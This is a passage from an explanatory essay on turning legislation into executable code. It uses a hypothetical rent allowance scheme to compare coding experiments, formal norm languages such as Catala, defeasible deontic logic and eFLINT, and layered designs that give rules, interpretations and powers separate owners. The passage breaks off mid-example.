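| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

For the "cleaned" figures, the researchers made the spelling and tense of terms consistent, removed words such as "the" and repaired rules that would not run. The 2025 preprint presents these figures as a semantic match, or a match in meaning. That label is generous, since Witt and colleagues write that their cleaning conventions dealt mainly with syntax.

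Agreement on terms was bound to rise once the coders had a common list to copy from, so agreement on rules is more informative. Exact matching is a strict test for rules, because a rule combines several terms and one difference in wording can prevent a match. But even after cleaning, and with a shared vocabulary, fewer than four rules in ten matched.

Some of the differences were harmless. For example, one section gives an exclusive right over certain works "other than a computer program". Two coders encoded this in different but technically sound ways. One put the condition into a single rule, while the other wrote a general rule, an exception for computer programs and a statement that the exception prevails.

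Other differences could affect someone's legal position. For the exception covering "research or study", one coder used a single term for both activities and another used a separate term for each. An Australian court had considered research and study separately, so the single term risked departing from the law. The Act also lists matters that a decision-maker "shall" have regard to when judging whether a use is fair. One of the three coders left out this obligation and encoded the matters as ordinary statements.

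*Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2021), an earlier account of the experiment, attributes the divergence to the complexity of statutory interpretation, the coding language, and differences in how finely the coders divided the text. More discussion of terms would help mainly with the last of these. Witt and colleagues recommend starting with fine-grained terms, since coders can combine them later.

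The preprint on coding methodology reports a follow-up with two groups of four law students in Dhaka. After training, and while the researchers monitored them, the groups agreed on 88.9% of terms and 86.7% of rules before matching by meaning. When they worked independently, agreement fell to 46.83% of terms and 18.05% of rules. Matching by meaning raised these figures to 58.22% and 37.5%. Here the researchers did compare meanings by hand, so the results can't be compared directly with the cleaned figures from the first experiment.

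Both experiments were tiny, and they share a design problem. The higher scores always came from sections 31, 32 and 36 of the Act, and the lower ones from the fair dealing exceptions. Witt and colleagues warn that their two phases are not directly comparable for this reason. The fair dealing exceptions may be harder for coders to encode in the same way, in which case the meeting and the monitoring would explain less of the difference in scores. Researchers could check this by having two groups of coders encode the same sections, one with agreed terms and one without.

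People can also agree on an encoding that is inaccurate. If the two people encoding provision 2 agree on a term called reportedInTime, their rules could match perfectly without showing whether the term counts calendar or working days. The shared list therefore needs definitions as well as names, and separate terms for the dates of the change, posting and receipt. The names also need to be clear. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) used language models to draft rules and criticised the name compliedWithClauseC because it leaves unclear which clause it refers to.

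Independent encoding is labor-intensive. According to anecdotal reports in the methodology preprint, a proficient coder gets through four or five pages of legal text a day, and burnout is common. An office with a long regulation might reserve double encoding for the provisions where a mistake would deprive someone of money or a right. The rent allowance is short enough to encode twice in full.

### Who settles a disagreement

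When the two encodings are ready, the office can run both on the same invented cases. If one program marks the report of 17 March as late and the other doesn't, the coders have found a disagreement about the law that needs a ruling. Differences in how the rules are written need no ruling if the rules always give the same answer. This comparison won't catch an assumption that both coders share, so a lawyer should still read the record.

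The coders can often resolve a difference by doing more legal research. Witt and colleagues set out steps based on how Australian courts read statutes. The coder reads the provision, then the rest of the Act and relevant material such as case law, and considers what the legislature was trying to achieve. If the meaning is still unclear, she turns to the courts' general presumptions about statutory language. She then returns to the provision, writes the code and tests it, preferably against decided cases. A simple definition may need only the text, its context and its purpose.

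Some questions will still be open after this work. The coders in the experiment marked terms such as "sufficient acknowledgment" with an asterisk to show that a person would have to interpret them, and "unreasonable" in provision 4 should be marked the same way. How to count days is different, because one answer can apply to every tenant and the program can't calculate a deadline without it. Someone with the authority to settle the question should choose that answer, rather than leaving it to a majority of the coders.

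An official's decision may still be provisional. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026), a preprint on small and medium enterprises in Korea, describes a transitional clause that protected some firms until 31 March 2018 after the size limits changed. On one reading, a protected firm that was still too large after that date got three more years of grace. On the other, it lost its status immediately. Bae wrote out both readings and adopted the second, which matched the companies' own disclosures in 130 of the 189 cases where the readings differed. This suggests that the second reading was more common in practice, but it does not settle the law. Korea's Ministry of Government Legislation issues interpretations that officials generally follow, but the courts can disagree.

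Similarly, the legal officer's decision to use calendar days for the rent allowance can bind the office's coders and caseworkers, but not a court. The most durable solution is for the body that enacted the scheme to insert the word "calendar" into provision 2. The Italian legislature made a comparable change in its 1993 law, which specified that officials should take the constituencies in order of increasing population. This removed the ambiguity about order but didn't prevent the unassigned seats.

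### Code that mirrors the text

Legal isomorphism means giving code the same structure as its norm source, ideally with one block of code for each provision. If the legislature amends provision 2, the developer knows which block to open, and a lawyer can compare the two side by side. According to COHUBICOL's summary, Waddington wants coding to be traceable to the legislation and free of added assumptions about procedure or implementation. Traceability is realistic, but avoiding every added assumption is much harder, since even the 14-day deadline requires one.

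Coppola's program shows that following the structure of a law doesn't settle every coding decision. Its five phases correspond to the articles of the Italian law, but he had to write three versions of one step because the order of the articles didn't determine how to interleave the operations within them. Another article refers to the votes "of all the lists", but the official worksheets add up only the lists that had qualified for seats, so a literal implementation of that article would have started from a different total.

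The relevant law may also lie outside the provisions being encoded. In the Korean case, the transitional clause is in the addenda to an amending decree. A program that encoded only the main provisions would have applied the new size limits to protected firms from 2015, three years too early. The definitions section of the Australian Copyright Act affects almost every other section, so its content can't stay in one block. Witt and colleagues found it helpful to map such links before coding. For the rent allowance, the method of counting days might come from a general statute on time limits rather than from any of the scheme's five provisions.

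Sileno considers a weaker form of isomorphism more reasonable, in which the code mirrors an expert's interpretation of the text. The record of choices makes this practical by linking each provision to its entries, and each entry to the lines of code that depend on it. If a court rules that the 14 days are working days, the office changes the entry and the linked lines, even though the wording of provision 2 stays the same. If the code mirrored only the wording, the developer would see no sign that anything had changed.

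The programming language also limits how closely code can follow a norm source. Sileno points out that an imperative program, which consists of instructions to the machine, has no direct equivalent of a prohibition. Even after settling what a prohibition means, a coder still needs a language that can express it.

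## Choosing a formal language for duties, powers and exceptions

An ordinary program can squeeze provisions 1 to 3 of the rent allowance into three lines:

```
payment = max(0, 150 - 0.10 * max(0, income - 1000))
if days_since_change > 14 and not reported: breach = true
if overpayment > 0: deduct(overpayment)
```

The line for provision 1 encodes it faithfully. The line for provision 2 records a breach but contains no duty, so the program cannot represent a tenant who is late and still has to report. The line for provision 3 turns "may recover" into an instruction to deduct.

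Sileno considers declarative languages a better fit for norms. In these languages, a programmer states constraints, including negative ones such as "this should not occur", and a solver works out how to satisfy them. But dozens of languages fit that description, and they differ in what they can express. The practical way to choose is to check each provision for a calculation, an exception, a duty that someone can violate, a power, or a change over time.

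### A calculation with exceptions

Statutes usually give the general rule first and the exceptions afterwards, sometimes many paragraphs later. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) illustrates this with section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which lets people who sell their home leave the profit out of their taxable income. One paragraph caps the excluded profit at $250,000. A later paragraph replaces that figure with $500,000 for certain married couples, and another cancels the exclusion for anyone who used it for a different sale in the previous two years. Programmers normally work in the opposite order, with the most specific cases first and a catch-all at the end, so their code soon stops resembling the statute.

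Merigoux and colleagues built the Catala language on default logic, in which a conclusion holds unless an exception applies. Its core construct is the default term, written ⟨e₁, …, eₙ | c :- v⟩, where the e's are exceptions, c is a condition and v is a value. Catala evaluates a default term as follows:

- If exactly one exception produces a value, that value is the result.
- If two or more exceptions produce values, the program stops with a conflict error.
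- If no exception produces a value and c is true, the result is v.
- If no exception produces a value and c is false, the result is empty.

An exception can itself be a default term with its own exceptions. In simplified Catala notation, a coder might write provision 1 as a base case and two exceptions:

```
definition payment equals 150

exception definition payment
  under condition income > 1000
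  consequence equals 150 - 0.10 * (income - 1000)

exception definition payment
  under condition income > 2500
  consequence equals 0
```

With an income of 800 euros, neither exception applies and the payment is 150. With 1,300 euros, only the reduction applies and the payment is 120. With 2,600 euros, both exceptions apply, one giving −10 and the other 0, so the program stops. The coder then has to decide which one prevails. Here she would make the zero payment an exception to the reduction, which gives this term:

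⟨ ⟨ ⟨ | income > 2500 :- 0⟩ | income > 1000 :- 150 − 0.10 × (income − 1000)⟩ | true :- 150⟩

At 2,600 euros, the innermost term now produces 0, which overrides both the reduction and the base case.

An if-then program with the two conditions in the same order would return −10 without warning, because 2,600 is more than 1,000. The order of the branches is the only record of the rules' priority, and a developer who inserts a new branch can accidentally change which rule prevails.

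The office does not need Catala for this formula alone, because the single line with two maxima is shorter and equally correct. Catala becomes useful when the exceptions come from separate paragraphs, because the coder can place each piece of code directly beneath the paragraph it implements.

Merigoux and colleagues used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the core steps of Catala's compiler are correct. The compiler also rejects circular definitions. *CUTECat* (2024) adds a testing method called concolic execution, which runs a program on actual inputs, records the conditions that determined its path, and calculates new inputs that lead to other paths. This method could expose the conflict in the first version of provision 1 by finding an income above 2,500 euros.

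Neither technique shows that the coder has read the law correctly. Formalising a text can reveal mistakes in other programs, although accounts of Catala's best-known success differ. Merigoux and colleagues report that they found a bug in the official implementation of French family benefits. According to Bae, Catala's results matched the official simulator, and a rule was missing from OpenFisca, a separate platform for tax and benefit calculations.

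Dates often cause trouble in legal calculations. One month after 31 January could mean the last day of February or 1 March. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) explains that Catala coders can specify a rounding rule for such cases, which they should justify with a legal reference or interpretation. Without a rule, the program can stop with an error. The rent allowance doesn't need a rounding rule because its deadlines are in days and weeks rather than months.

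Logic programs handle exceptions differently. *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (2024) encodes a procedure for awarding school places, under which a student can obtain a place if she meets a requirement and "not exception" holds. The "not" is negation as failure, so the program treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it. Nobody has to prove the absence of every possible exception, but a missing record has the same effect as a record that no exception exists. If the rent office forgot to enter that a tenant was in debt counselling, a program like this would treat her as if she were not.

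Catala's main limit is that its programs are essentially functions from inputs to outputs. Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2025), in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, note that neither Catala nor RegelSpraak, the Dutch tax language, has built-in concepts of permission, obligation or power. A coder using Catala can calculate the 90-euro overpayment but has to invent her own way to represent the office's power to recover it. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes extending Catala with operators for duties and time.

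### Rules that defeat other rules

Defeasible deontic logic allows exceptions to duties and permissions. Its defeasible rules have the form r: a₁, …, aₙ ⇒ c, where r is the rule's name, the a's are premises and c is a conclusion that holds unless something defeats it. The conclusion can be marked [O] for an obligation, [F] for a prohibition or [P] for a permission. Strict rules, usually written with → instead of ⇒, allow no exceptions and suit definitions, such as "a payment above the entitlement is an overpayment". A superiority relation determines which of two conflicting rules prevails, with r₂ > r₁ meaning that r₂ prevails over r₁.

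Horner and colleagues work with an Australian telecommunications code under which a supplier may not close a customer's complaint except in certain circumstances, such as when the customer consents. A coder could write part of it like this:

```
r1: complaint          => [F] closeComplaint
r2: complaint, consent => [P] closeComplaint
r2 > r1
```

To prove that the supplier may close a complaint, a reasoning program must first find an applicable rule with that conclusion. Rule r2 applies if the customer has consented. For every rule with the opposite conclusion, here r1, the program must then show either that the rule's premises are not met or that a stronger rule defeats it. Since r2 is superior to r1, the permission holds.

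If the coder forgets the line r2 > r1, the program can prove neither the permission nor the prohibition. Catala would stop with an error in a comparable situation. This program instead returns "not proved" to software that checks only whether the supplier is under a prohibition, and a careless developer could treat that as permission.

Provisions 3 and 4 of the rent allowance follow the same pattern:

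```
r3: overpaid         => [P] recover
r4: overpaid, waived => [F] recover
r4 > r3
```

Once an official waives recovery, the permission to recover the money no longer holds, even though the tenant was overpaid. In ordinary logic, adding a fact never removes a conclusion. The superiority relation works well here because both rules belong to one scheme. If they came from different sources of norms, someone would also need the authority to rank them.

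These rules still leave out the debt that the office creates through recovery under provision 3. They treat recovery only as something the office is allowed to do, like sitting in a reading room.

### Duties that follow from a violation

Standard deontic logic is the textbook logic of obligation, and it has no defeasible rules. It adds an operator O to ordinary logic, so that O(A) means "A is obligatory". A is forbidden if O(not A), and permitted if A is not forbidden. Two of its principles are that if A is obligatory and B follows logically from A, then B is obligatory too, and that nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden.

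These principles cause trouble when someone breaks a rule. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, uses a well-known example about a holiday cottage, adapted from Prakken and Sergot. The cottage must not have a fence or a dog. If it has a dog, it must have both a fence and a warning sign. Suppose it has a dog:

1. O(no fence and no dog), so O(no fence).
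2. There is a dog, so O(fence and sign), and therefore O(fence).
3. The fence is now both obligatory and forbidden, which the logic rules out.

Under these regulations, there should ideally be no dog and no fence, but an owner who keeps a dog anyway should at least put up a fence and a sign. People have no difficulty with this, but standard deontic logic has only one obligation operator, O, for both the ideal and the second-best situation, so the regulations become inconsistent as soon as someone violates them.

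Putting the whole condition inside the operator, as in O(if dog, then fence and sign), removes the contradiction, but the coder can no longer derive a duty to put up a fence from the fact that there is a dog. The formula also adds nothing, because it already follows from O(no dog). In ordinary logic, any statement that begins "if there is a dog" is true when there is no dog.

Logicians call duties of this kind contrary-to-duty obligations. Benefit rules contain many of them, since much of the text deals with late reports, overpayments and missed appointments. Defeasible deontic logic suits such rules better because it includes compensatory obligations, which apply when someone has breached another obligation.

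Input/output logic takes a more radical approach. Ordinary logic works with statements that are either true or false, but a command such as "close the door" is neither. This problem is called Jørgensen's dilemma. Input/output logic therefore represents a norm as a pair (a, x), in which a is a condition and x is what ought to happen. The logician then chooses the rules for deriving new pairs from existing ones.

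One candidate rule chains norms, so that (a, x) and (a and x, y) give (a, y). Wiles's example starts with "you should work out daily" and "if you work out daily, you should eat plenty". The rule then gives "you should eat plenty", even for someone who never exercises. A modified rule gives (a, x and y) instead, which keeps the two together as "you should work out and eat plenty".

Wiles implemented several of these rules, but his implementation does not cover the cottage problem. He says people most need formal methods for reasoning about what follows when a rule has been broken. An office that expects late reports should therefore test a language on a case like the cottage before adopting it.

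### Powers and the party on the other side

Sileno compares three traditions by the concepts they include. Control models, which govern access to computer systems, have permissions and prohibitions. Deontic logics add obligations. Only the framework of the American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld, published in 1913, also has powers, and only Hohfeld's framework always names two parties. In his scheme, whenever one party has a certain legal position, the other has a matching one:

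| One party has | The other party has | Example from the rent allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Claim | The tenant must report a change of income, and the office is entitled to the report |
| Liberty | No-claim | The tenant may take a better-paid job, and the office has no right to stop her |
| Power | Liability | The office can turn an overpayment into a debt, and the tenant's position is open to that change |
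| Immunity | Disability | After a waiver, the office can no longer create that debt, and the tenant is safe from it |

"Liability" here means being subject to someone else's power and implies no blame. When the tenant objects under provision 5, she holds the power and the office has the liability.

DPCL, the language that Sileno and colleagues proposed, represents these positions as frames with fixed slots. Provision 3 could look like this:

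```
overpaid -> power {
  holder: office
  action: #recover
  consequence: +duty {
    holder: tenant
    counterparty: office
    action: #repay
  }
}
```

In this notation, # marks an event and + creates something. The frame specifies who can act, what they have to do and what changes as a result. An overpayment alone creates no duty to repay, so the tenant owes the 90 euros only if the office decides to recover them.

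A person can also have a power without permission to use it. Suppose a manager forbids caseworkers to recover amounts under 50 euros, and one of them sends a tenant a letter to recover 40 euros anyway. If the instruction removes only his permission, the tenant owes the money and the caseworker has broken a rule. If it removes his power, the letter creates no debt. A coder who writes "if amount >= 50 then create debt" has implicitly chosen the second reading.

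Van Binsbergen and colleagues keep permission and power separate in eFLINT, a language for executable norms. A forbidden action counts as a violation but still takes effect, unless the coder adds a condition that prevents the effect.

### Conditions that last and events that happen

The arrow in the DPCL frame matters as well. Sileno's bicycle and raised hand illustrate two kinds of rule: transformational rules, which hold as long as a condition holds, and reactive rules, which an event triggers. DPCL uses a different arrow for each:

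```
bike -> vehicle
auction -> { #raise_hand => +bid }
```

The second line combines the two. Raising a hand creates a bid only while an auction is in progress.

In provision 3, the single arrow means the office has the power to recover only while there is an overpayment. If the tenant notices the mistake and pays back the 90 euros herself, the power disappears. If the coder had instead written a reactive rule, in which the event of overpaying creates the power, it would remain after the repayment, and the office could demand the same 90 euros again unless another rule removed the power.

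An ordinary if-then statement doesn't specify which kind of rule the programmer meant. The computer checks the condition when it reaches the statement, and whether the result lasts depends on how often the statement runs and whether anything resets the variable.

### Duties and powers that change over time

An office that reopens an old case needs to know which duties existed on a past date. The event calculus, which Kowalski and Sergot introduced in 1986, determines this by treating a fact as true at a given time if an earlier event started it and no event ended it in between. If a change of income on 1 March starts the tenant's duty to report and her report on 12 March ends it, then the duty existed on 10 March but not on 13 March.

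Several norm languages work this way. InstAL, the Institutional Action Language, describes institutions in terms of duties and powers, mainly for multi-agent systems. It translates these descriptions into answer set programming, in which a solver finds every set of facts consistent with the rules. Van Binsbergen and colleagues designed eFLINT to cover a wider range of norm sources, including laws, contracts and internal policies, and to connect to running software.

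Provision 2 suits this family because the duty begins with one event and ends with another. In simplified eFLINT notation:

```
Event income-change Related to tenant
  Creates report-duty(tenant, office)

Duty report-duty Holder tenant Claimant office
  Violated when deadline-passed(tenant)

Act report Actor tenant
  Terminates report-duty(tenant, office)
```

If the tenant has not reported by the deadline, the duty is violated but stays in force until she reports. The three-line program records the breach but not the continuing duty. If an office wanted an official to declare the breach first, as in Sileno and colleagues' library example, it could treat deadline-passed as a reason to consult the official rather than as an automatic violation.

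eFLINT has no clock, so another program or a person has to supply the fact deadline-passed. The coder can declare such a fact "open", so that it can be true, false or unknown. If the value is unknown when the program needs it, the program pauses and requests it. This is useful when an official has not yet decided on which day the tenant's income changed. If deadline-passed were an ordinary "closed" fact, the unknown value would count as false and the tenant would appear to be on time.

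Event-based encodings also let people check more than single cases. One version of eFLINT uses Clingo, an answer set solver, and can search for sequences of events in which every action was permitted but someone still violated a duty. In the rent allowance, it would find the tenant who does nothing forbidden but lets 14 days pass. In a separate experiment, researchers translated eFLINT into input for a model checker, a tool that examines all possible sequences within set limits. An office could use a model checker to check that no objection stays undecided forever, but it would first have to limit the possible values to a finite set and rule out unknown facts.

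Van Binsbergen and colleagues list 11 software systems that use eFLINT. Most are prototypes, but a data-exchange platform belonging to a programme of the Dutch infrastructure ministry has been in operation since October 2025. Its rules are 1,543 lines of eFLINT. On four sample test scenarios, the Clingo-based version took 0.4 to 3.7 seconds, while the older interpreter took 15 to 19 seconds on the three scenarios with reported times. This is good evidence that an event-based language can run in a real service. It is weaker evidence that one would work for benefit decisions, because the platform checks data transactions, which rarely involve questions like whether recovery is unreasonable.

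The language has no general way to give one norm priority over another, and neither version can report which rules made a fact true. Lawyers without programming experience find it hard to use, so the designers intend them to work in a simpler companion language, FLINT, while programmers refine the generated code. In practice, this split made it hard for the two groups to work together. Merigoux and colleagues instead recommend that a lawyer and a programmer write Catala code side by side.

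Negation can cause subtler failures. Suppose a rule makes a bidder the auctioneer if nobody else is the auctioneer. With three bidders, any of them could fill the role, and the rule doesn't determine which. The older eFLINT interpreter picked one in a way users could not predict. The Clingo version returns several answers, which at least shows the coder that the rule is incomplete.

### What ODRL and XACML leave out

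Many organisations already use simpler policy languages, such as XACML, which governs access to data. When someone requests a file, one component compares the request with the policy, using attributes such as the person's role, and another grants or refuses access. Administrators can therefore change the policy without rewriting the rest of the system.

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) describes how people may use digital material. In an example Sileno discusses, an organisation offers permission to play items from its media catalogue that are shorter than 60 minutes. The policy is a short list of labelled fields, and Sileno calls ODRL a success story because almost any IT practitioner can read it. This is an advantage over the logics above, which few people outside the field can read.

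The simplicity has drawbacks, however. XACML and ODRL give no built-in way to describe Hohfeldian powers. ODRL has a category named "obligation", but van Binsbergen and colleagues consider it closer to a permission. ODRL also lacks a fixed semantics, an official definition of what each policy requires a computer to do, so two systems can read the same policy and act differently. A working group is drafting such a definition. In addition, software that controls data only during use cannot enforce a duty to delete a copy a year later.

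For the rent allowance, XACML would be a sensible way to control which caseworkers can open a tenant's file, and ODRL could describe the terms on which the office shares income data with another agency. Neither language can represent the fact that a caseworker's decision creates a debt. An office can also combine languages. In one experiment with medical data, researchers encoded parts of the EU's data protection regulation and a consortium's agreement in eFLINT and generated access rules from them.

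### Whether to agree on a standard

Sileno lists 31 languages and tools for encoding norms, in addition to the specialised policy languages for computer networks and data access. He considers it essentially impossible for them to work together, because their designers built each one for particular tasks and areas of law. An office that writes its rules in one language would have to encode them again to switch to another. Sileno and colleagues also found no common basis for comparing the languages.

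A single standard language would remove much of this duplication, but its designers would have to take sides on questions that logicians still dispute. Some logics treat a prohibition on doing something as an obligation not to do it, while others treat the two as distinct. eFLINT treats a prohibition as the absence of a permission, so it cannot represent a conflict between an explicit permission and an explicit prohibition. A standard that adopted one of these views would make some norms harder to express. A standard language might also be slower, since van Binsbergen and colleagues acknowledge that a language built for one application could perform better than eFLINT.

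Sileno proposes to standardise the structure first (roles, relationships of power and intervention points) and possibly the individual components later. For the rent allowance, such a standard might require separate components for the calculation, the reporting duty and the waiver decision, and specify who can act on each. The office could then write the payment formula in Catala and the reporting duty in eFLINT. DPCL is a step in this direction. Sileno and colleagues describe it as a template that programmers would translate into other languages, rather than a complete formal language.

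This requires less agreement than a full standard, but it leaves meaning unsettled. Suppose two agencies exchange the same duty frame for provision 2. If one system ends a duty when the tenant violates it and the other keeps it in force, they will give different answers about whether she still has to report. ODRL already has this weakness. Hohfeld's two-party frames are also not neutral, because some norms, such as a public smoking ban, have no obvious claimant. Sileno and colleagues hypothesized that DPCL could become a common language, but said this still had to be tested.

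Van Binsbergen and colleagues favour an intermediate language with a precise meaning, with several languages for different users built on top of it. That would prevent the disagreement about the late tenant, but designers would have to agree on much more before anyone could use it. Starting with the structure seems more realistic, provided agencies that exchange norms also exchange test cases with expected answers.

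### Languages by need

An office will often need more than one of these languages, and a plain formula is enough for a simple calculation.

| Need | Suitable languages | What people can verify | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation with exceptions | Catala | That the core compilation steps are correct and no definitions are circular; tests can find conflicting exceptions | Two exceptions apply at once, or a date calculation has two possible results |
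| Exception to a duty or permission | Defeasible deontic logic | Which conclusions follow and which rule prevails | A missing priority leaves the question undecided |
| Duty that someone can violate | eFLINT, InstAL, or defeasible deontic logic with compensatory obligations | Whether a given case or sequence of events breaches the duty | A breach leads to contradictory duties, or ends a duty that should continue |
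| Power | eFLINT or InstAL; DPCL for design | Which acts create or end duties, once the norms are in an executable language | The code treats a power as a permission or an automatic step |
| Change over time | Event calculus, InstAL, eFLINT | What held on a given date, and whether any sequence leads to an unwanted result | A status ends too early or lasts too long |
| Access to data and terms of use | XACML for access, ODRL for terms of use | Whether an XACML policy allows a request; for ODRL, only after the parties fix its meaning | Duties that outlast the access go unenforced, or two systems read a policy differently |

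## Separating rules from the powers to change and override them

An office could write each provision of the rent allowance in a well-chosen language and still end up with a monolithic encoding. Suppose one program contains the payment formula, the legal officer's reading of "14 days" and the list of officials who can waive recovery. Only the developers can then change any of these, even though the formula belongs to the legislature, the reading to the legal officer and the list to the head of the office.

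A layered norm infrastructure separates rules, interpretations, priorities among rules, and the powers to override or change the rules, and each part has an owner. Much of the theory behind this design comes from Sileno's work on normware.

### What normware regulates

The obvious examples of normware are directives that a computer can process, such as access policies, data-sharing agreements and digital consent forms. Sileno sorts normware by whether it regulates behaviour, qualification or expectations. In the cookie jar example from Sileno's lecture slides, "You are prohibited to eat cookies" regulates behaviour. Before anyone can apply the rule, someone has to settle what counts as a cookie and as eating, which is qualification. If the rule is instead that the jar must be full, the system also needs an expectation about how the world works, namely that eating cookies destroys them and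 leaves the jar less full. The "norm" in normware therefore refers to what is normal as well as what is normative.

In the rent allowance, the duty to report regulates behaviour, and the definition of income regulates qualification, meaning what counts as income. The office may also expect letters to arrive within two days. The duty, the definition and the expectation change for different reasons. A legislature amends the duty and a court reinterprets "income", but the post can slow down without any decision about rent. A programmer who writes "late if received after 16 days" has merged a 14-day rule with a two-day expectation. When letters start taking four days, the next programmer can't tell whether 16 days is a legal limit.

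Sileno also counts some devices as normware. A traffic light regulates drivers who know nothing about its mechanism, and a locked door stops people whether or not they understand why. By the same reasoning, a statistical model that flags unusual claims is normware, because it encodes a standard for what is normal. An office that uses such a model should therefore give it an owner and decide who can overrule it, as with a written rule. But this makes the category very wide. Sileno thinks any computer program has a normative interpretation, so the label alone doesn't separate good designs from bad ones.

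Sileno compares different kinds of directives by describing each with a target and a direction. The target is a state of affairs, and the direction is to reach it or avoid it. Two directives conflict if they have the same target and opposite directions, even if one is a line of code and the other a trained model.

### Primary and secondary drivers

Suppose a caseworker instructs a system to deduct 30 euros from a tenant's next payment. One system simply makes the deduction. Another first checks for conflicting directives, such as a pending decision on waiver, a court order or the regulation that protects people in debt counselling, any of which can stop the deduction.

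Sileno calls the first system code-driven because the instruction is its primary driver, which it simply executes. He calls the second code-guided because the instruction is a secondary driver, which guides the system but which other directives can override. Hildebrandt's criticism of code-driven law applies to code-driven systems, and Sileno's answer to her depends on building more code-guided ones.

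A system can't consist of secondary drivers alone. The step that looks for a court order has to run every time, without waiting for another step to approve it. Sileno accepts that at some low level, components will simply execute their instructions. He regards the boundary between primary and secondary drivers as a fundamental design choice, which conventional ways of describing software tend to hide. He also suggests secondary drivers could differ in strength, so that a court order would weigh more than a manager's guideline.

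### One controller or several

The simplest arrangement is first-order control, in which someone supplies a goal and the system acts on it. A developer supplies the goal through instructions, and a data scientist through labelled examples. Nothing in the system checks whether the goal is still right. If an administration changes its policy, some cases may belong in a different category, but a model trained on the old labels will keep sorting them the old way. Sileno observes that most machine-learning systems lack the feedback that would reveal this mismatch.

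Second-order control adds a broader goal that determines which narrower goal to pursue. The rent office's broader goal might be to correct payments without causing hardship, and it could recover overpayments at once or in instalments. If immediate recovery pushes tenants into arrears, managers can see that it works against the broader goal and switch to instalments.

This still assumes one organisation with one set of aims. In plural second-order control, several parties issue directives at both levels. The legislature, the office, a court and a privacy regulator may all have a say in how the office recovers money, and they may disagree. The system then needs ways to resolve their conflicts, which someone must have chosen beforehand.

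On his slides, Sileno calls the single-organisation architecture "totalitarian" and the plural one "participatory". The second label is too strong, because whether a plural system is participatory depends on which powers the weaker parties hold. If every instruction from the office outranks a tenant's, the tenant appears in the diagram but has no influence.

### Assigning owners and powers

Sileno offers a way of thinking about systems rather than a procedure for building them, but an office can turn it into five decisions:

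1. List the norm sources, with the body that issued each one, its scope and its dates.
2. Give each layer an owner who answers for its content.
3. State who may amend each layer, and how.
4. Choose a method for resolving conflicts.
5. Decide what stays hard-coded.

The list for the rent allowance would include the scheme itself, national privacy law, the regulation on debt counselling, the office's recovery policy and any relevant judgments. A possible division of the layers looks like this:

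| Layer | Example | Owner | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | The payment formula, with the dates of each version | The legislature | The legislature |
| Interpretations | The 14 days are calendar days | The legal officer | The legal officer or a court |
| Expectations | Letters usually arrive within two days | The caseworkers' manager | The manager, after checking recent post |
| Priorities | National law prevails over office policy | The legal officer | The legislature for laws, the head of the office for its own policies |
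| Powers | Which officials can waive recovery | The head of the office | The head of the office, within the scheme |
| Hard-coded core | The log of changes and the check on each user's powers | The IT department | The IT department, with an outside auditor's consent |

One person can own a rule while another has the power to amend it. The legal officer, for example, maintains the interpretations and has to explain them, but a court can replace an interpretation even if she objects.

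Amendment rules need particular care because they can apply to themselves. In *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?*, King, Dignum and Jonker treat amendment using counts-as rules, under which a majority vote might count as a rule change. They point out that such a change alters the social reality on which its own legality depends. Suppose a committee votes by majority to require unanimity, then passes another change by majority an hour later. The second change is valid only if the unanimity rule had not yet taken effect. The office should therefore record when each amendment took effect and which amendment rule applied at the time.

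For the last decision, Sileno's slides offer the slogan "do not hard-code what is soft-coded". He means that power relationships vary from place to place, so people should be able to reprogram them. A practical test is whether anyone outside the IT department has the authority to change the item. The legislature can change the 1,000-euro threshold, so the threshold belongs in the rules layer. Subtraction can stay in the core because nobody needs the authority to change how it works. The log of changes also belongs in the core, because officials shouldn't be able to switch it off while using their powers.

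### Ways to resolve a conflict

A superiority relation can settle which rule prevails within one scheme. When rules from different schemes conflict, the office also needs grounds for the ranking that other institutions will accept. Legal systems generally use three: a norm of higher rank beats a lower one, a specific norm beats a general one, and a later norm beats an earlier one. A program can apply these criteria easily if the office has recorded each norm's issuing body, scope and date.

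However, the criteria can conflict. If a new city ordinance contradicts an old national statute, the ordinance is more recent but the statute ranks higher, and rank normally comes first. Choosing between an old, specific exemption and a new, general statute of the same rank is harder. Lawyers often presume that the exemption survives, but the legislature may have meant to repeal it. Sileno notes that in hard cases judges also rely on values and unstated preferences. A program should therefore apply the criteria only in an agreed order, and pass the case to a person when that order does not settle it.

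Voting suits conflicts between parties of equal standing. Suppose three cities share the rent allowance software and have to choose one way of reminding tenants to report changes:

| City | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Letter | Text message | Phone call |
| East | Text message | Phone call | Letter |
| South | Phone call | Letter | Text message |

Letters beat text messages by two votes to one, text messages beat phone calls by two to one, and phone calls beat letters by two to one, so no option beats both of the others. If the cities vote on two options and then put the winner against the remaining one, the remaining option always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the result. A voting method therefore needs an owner, like any other rule. Voting is also unsuitable if one party has legal authority over the others, since three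 cities can't override a national statute by voting.

Sileno suggests borrowing from evolutionary computation and letting the directives that cause the least conflict survive. This might work for tuning network traffic. In a benefits office it would be dangerous, because rights cause conflict by design, and the tenant's right to object would be among the first to be eliminated.

Formal argumentation, another method on his list, represents directives as arguments and uses the attacks among them to determine which survive. It is most useful when a norm that has defeated another is itself defeated.

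### Three laws on income records

Suppose a city's fraud unit asks the rent office for a tenant's income records. Three norms bear on the request:

- **A:** a national privacy law forbids the office to share income records.
- **B:** a city ordinance requires the office to share them with the fraud unit.
- **C:** a later national exemption allows sharing for fraud inquiries.

The privacy law and the ordinance contradict each other, and the privacy law prevails because it has the higher rank. The exemption has the same rank as the privacy law but is later and more specific, so it overrides the privacy law. The exemption and the ordinance don't conflict, because the exemption allows what the ordinance requires.

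The simplest method in formal argumentation accepts an argument once the arguments already accepted defeat everything that defeats it. It starts with nothing and repeats the step until the result stops changing:

```
S0 = {}
S1 = {C}       nothing defeats C
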